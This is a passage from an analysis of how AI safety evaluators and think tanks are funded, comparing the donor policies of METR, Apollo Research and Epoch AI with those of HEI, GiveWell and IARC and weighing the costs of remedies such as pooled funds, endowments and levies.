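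HEI's main advantage is that its sponsors want different answers. If its studies began to favour the carmakers, the EPA would notice and could leave, and the carmakers would do the same if the studies began to favour the EPA. Neither the drinks companies nor Philip Morris had a co-sponsor with an opposing interest and enough money to matter.

A funder's reputation can also hurt the scientists it funds, even when rules protect their independence. The BMJ refuses papers on research funded by the tobacco industry, however good the methods. Scientists who took the foundation's money therefore lost credibility whether or not Philip Morris ever influenced them.

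A version of HEI for AI would need money from funders who disagree about regulation, such as Good Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, and both would have to accept the board. They have little reason to do so now. Carmakers joined HEI after the law already required them to study their exhaust, so they were going to pay for research anyway. A law requiring outside audits might give AI companies a similar motive, but California's legislators removed that requirement from SB 53.

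Advocates could copy only part of HEI's model. HEI can report that soot is associated with deaths because it leaves others to set the limit on soot. An AI institute could measure how often a safety test misses a dangerous ability, but if it also campaigned for licences, its sponsors would be paying for a policy conclusion as well as a measurement.

### Which AI groups take whose money

AI groups have written their rules mostly about money from AI companies and their staff.

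| Group | Money from AI companies | Donations from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refused, apart from free use of models | Refused |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refused from developers of the most advanced AI | Refused at present |
| Epoch AI | Accepted for joint projects | No stated rule |
| Apollo Research | Charged at market rates for its evaluations | No stated rule |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not stated | No published policy in early 2026 |

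The last row and the one on Tarbell both come from Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Transformer's article on Anthropic's donors discussed Longview Philanthropy but did not originally disclose that Longview had given money to Tarbell. The editors added a disclosure later.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI companies' employees. Its founder was open to such donations in an earlier post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. By early 2026, METR had told Transformer that it refused donations from executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that its practice was stricter than this. METR now accepts no donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. This also rules out gifts those employees direct through donor-advised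 funds, though METR can apply the rule only if it knows who directed the gift.

The refusal hasn't left METR short of money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months (METR's *Updates*), four times what it had received through the Audacious Project. But METR is unusually well known, and the same rule might ruin a new evaluator.

METR's rule has two gaps. It covers AI companies' employees but not their investors. METR's donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. METR also uses extensive free access to the companies' models. A company could withdraw that access after a harsh report, although METR could now probably pay for much of it. METR's conflict policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in each assessment.

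Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, takes nearly the opposite view. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge for their work, as evaluators in established industries do. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off work on companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the client still decides whether to hire Apollo again. METR avoids that pressure but depends on donors instead.

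Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence and whether it can publish the work. It also promises to disclose sponsorship and companies' access to data, which addresses a past mistake. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to many of them, but Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until December 2024. Rules that separate funders from research should therefore ban secrecy clauses as well as funders' control over publication.

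Epoch AI depends far more on one philanthropist's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, than the list of companies suggests. Epoch's *Funders* page gives the amounts of most donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's donations total $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Everyone else's total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the listed sum. These totals exclude contracts and one grant of unstated size, but no plausible amount for those would make Epoch's funding diverse. Like HEI, Epoch makes no policy recommendations, which limits how much this dependence could affect advocacy. Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and chip companies, so it has a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

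The charity evaluator GiveWell lets Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supply at most 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017, last updated December 2025). If they left, GiveWell would have to replace the money or cut its costs by up to a fifth, which would be painful but survivable. The cap doesn't remove every tie, since Cari Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's.

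Few AI groups could adopt that cap soon. For every $1 a group accepted from its main funder, it would need $4 from others. To keep its latest grant from Coefficient Giving, Epoch would have to raise about $91 million elsewhere, which is more than METR raised in its record six months. A group could start with a looser cap, such as half of its funding, and lower it as new donors arrive.

### No published rule on donors' shares

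Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of an internal document, requires anyone who investigates grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update the list every year. The organization's lawyers then recommend a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict or taking the investigator off it. Staff must disclose gifts worth more than $50 if they can't politely refuse them, and may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

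The summary contains no rule about shares that donors own. Staff must report accepting a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee, but no published rule covers a donor's stake in Anthropic when Coefficient Giving funds a group that evaluates the company. The internal policy may cover such shares. Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving, so its rules might apply to her personally, but this is unclear from the summary.

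The summary discourages staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees. It doesn't mention company boards, such as Anthropic's, where Luke Muehlhauser held a seat until 2024. However, staff must raise any other potential conflict with the lawyers.

Selling the shares would remove the conflict most completely. An easier rule would keep the donors out of decisions on grants to groups that evaluate AI companies or campaign on laws that affect them. Coefficient Giving could easily publish such a rule, and outsiders could then ask whether the organization had followed it. The rule would do less to prevent staff who know what the donors own from adjusting their advice without being asked.

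The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which decides whether substances cause cancer, has a stricter standard for its experts. It treats scientists as having a conflict of interest if a company with an interest in the outcome funds their department, even if they don't work on the funded project. Applied to AI, that standard could exclude many of the people who know most about dangerous models.

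The cancer agency handles that problem sensibly by inviting a few experts with conflicts of interest to answer questions at meetings, without letting them interpret the cancer data or help write the conclusions. A panel on AI could similarly ask former Anthropic researchers how a safety test works and leave the conclusions to others. The panel would need to watch for attempts to get around its rules. Before one of the cancer agency's meetings, interested parties invited several of the experts the agency had chosen to a conference the parties were holding. Somebody also offered to hide an expert's fee in a travel reimbursement.

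### What the remedies cost

The costs below are for an invented think tank that spends $5 million a year.

| Remedy | Influence it blocks | Influence that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Any one donor's control over topic, researcher or draft | The fund's manager chooses | Staff to run it, and donors who leave |
| Five-year unrestricted grant | Control over topics, and pressure from yearly renewals | Choice of group, and one renewal after five years | $25m committed in advance |
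| Endowment | All pressure from renewals | Choice of group, and any board seats | About $100m at once |
| Levy | Payers' control at all five points | Government sets topics and can suspend it | A law, and a fight to pass it |
| Public grants | Private donors' control | Politicians and officials | $5m a year from taxpayers |

Pooled funds work best when researchers don't know whose money they have. One hospital created such a fund but later revealed the company's name and had the doctor write a thank-you note. Lisa Bero, who studies sponsorship bias, worked at two institutions that tried pooling, and companies withdrew at both. Their withdrawal suggests that pooling blocked credit or influence they valued.

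Hiding the funder from grantees would be harder in AI safety because Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the field's money in 2025. A think tank that got an anonymous grant that year could probably have guessed its source. Pooling donations can also shift power between funders without reducing it. If Anthropic's employees give through a fund that Coefficient Giving manages, grantees have less reason to worry about each employee's opinion and more reason to worry about Coefficient Giving's. A pool would give grantees more independence if its managers came from outside the current funders and served fixed terms.

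The easiest improvement for an existing funder to make is to give long, unrestricted grants. Over ten years, a group on two-year grants faces four renewals, and a group on five-year grants faces one. If each renewal succeeds 80% of the time, the first group has a 41% chance of keeping its funding throughout and the second has an 80% chance. The director of the second group can therefore publish an unwelcome report in the first year without immediately thinking about the next application. The funder risks having to keep paying a group that turns out to be badly run, but it can reduce that risk by giving a short first grant and a long second one.

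An endowment gives a group more independence from its funders, but at a 5% payout it costs as much as twenty years of grants. It also removes useful pressure, since an endowed group can carry on for decades after its work stops being good. For example, no funder can silence the Future of Life Institute, but this also means that its donor Vitalik Buterin can't stop campaigns he dislikes. Endowments make the most sense for a few evaluators whose credibility depends on not needing anyone's approval.

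A levy best prevents those who pay from influencing the work they fund, but a small one raises little money. The super PACs on both sides of AI policy spent about $72 million on the 2026 elections. An Italian-style levy of 7% on that spending would raise about $5 million, enough for one think tank, and American courts would probably object to a tax on political speech. A charge on the computing power used to train large models would avoid that legal problem and could raise much more, but AI companies would have a strong reason to fight it.

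Public money already pays for a small part of this work. METR receives funding from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and has a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Government funding can leave researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and nonprofits paid for nearly all the trials of plasma from recovered patients. Politicians in India and the United States promoted the treatment outside the trials, which made it harder to recruit patients, but the researchers still published their results, many of which were disappointing.

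But public funding doesn't by itself protect work from its funders' influence. Staff at the NIH, a public agency, courted the drinks companies. An evaluator that relied on one government would also have trouble criticising that government's use of AI, and could lose its budget after an election. A group that got a third of its money each from governments, philanthropists and fees would have to please three kinds of funder, but it could survive losing any one of them more easily than Epoch could survive losing Coefficient Giving.
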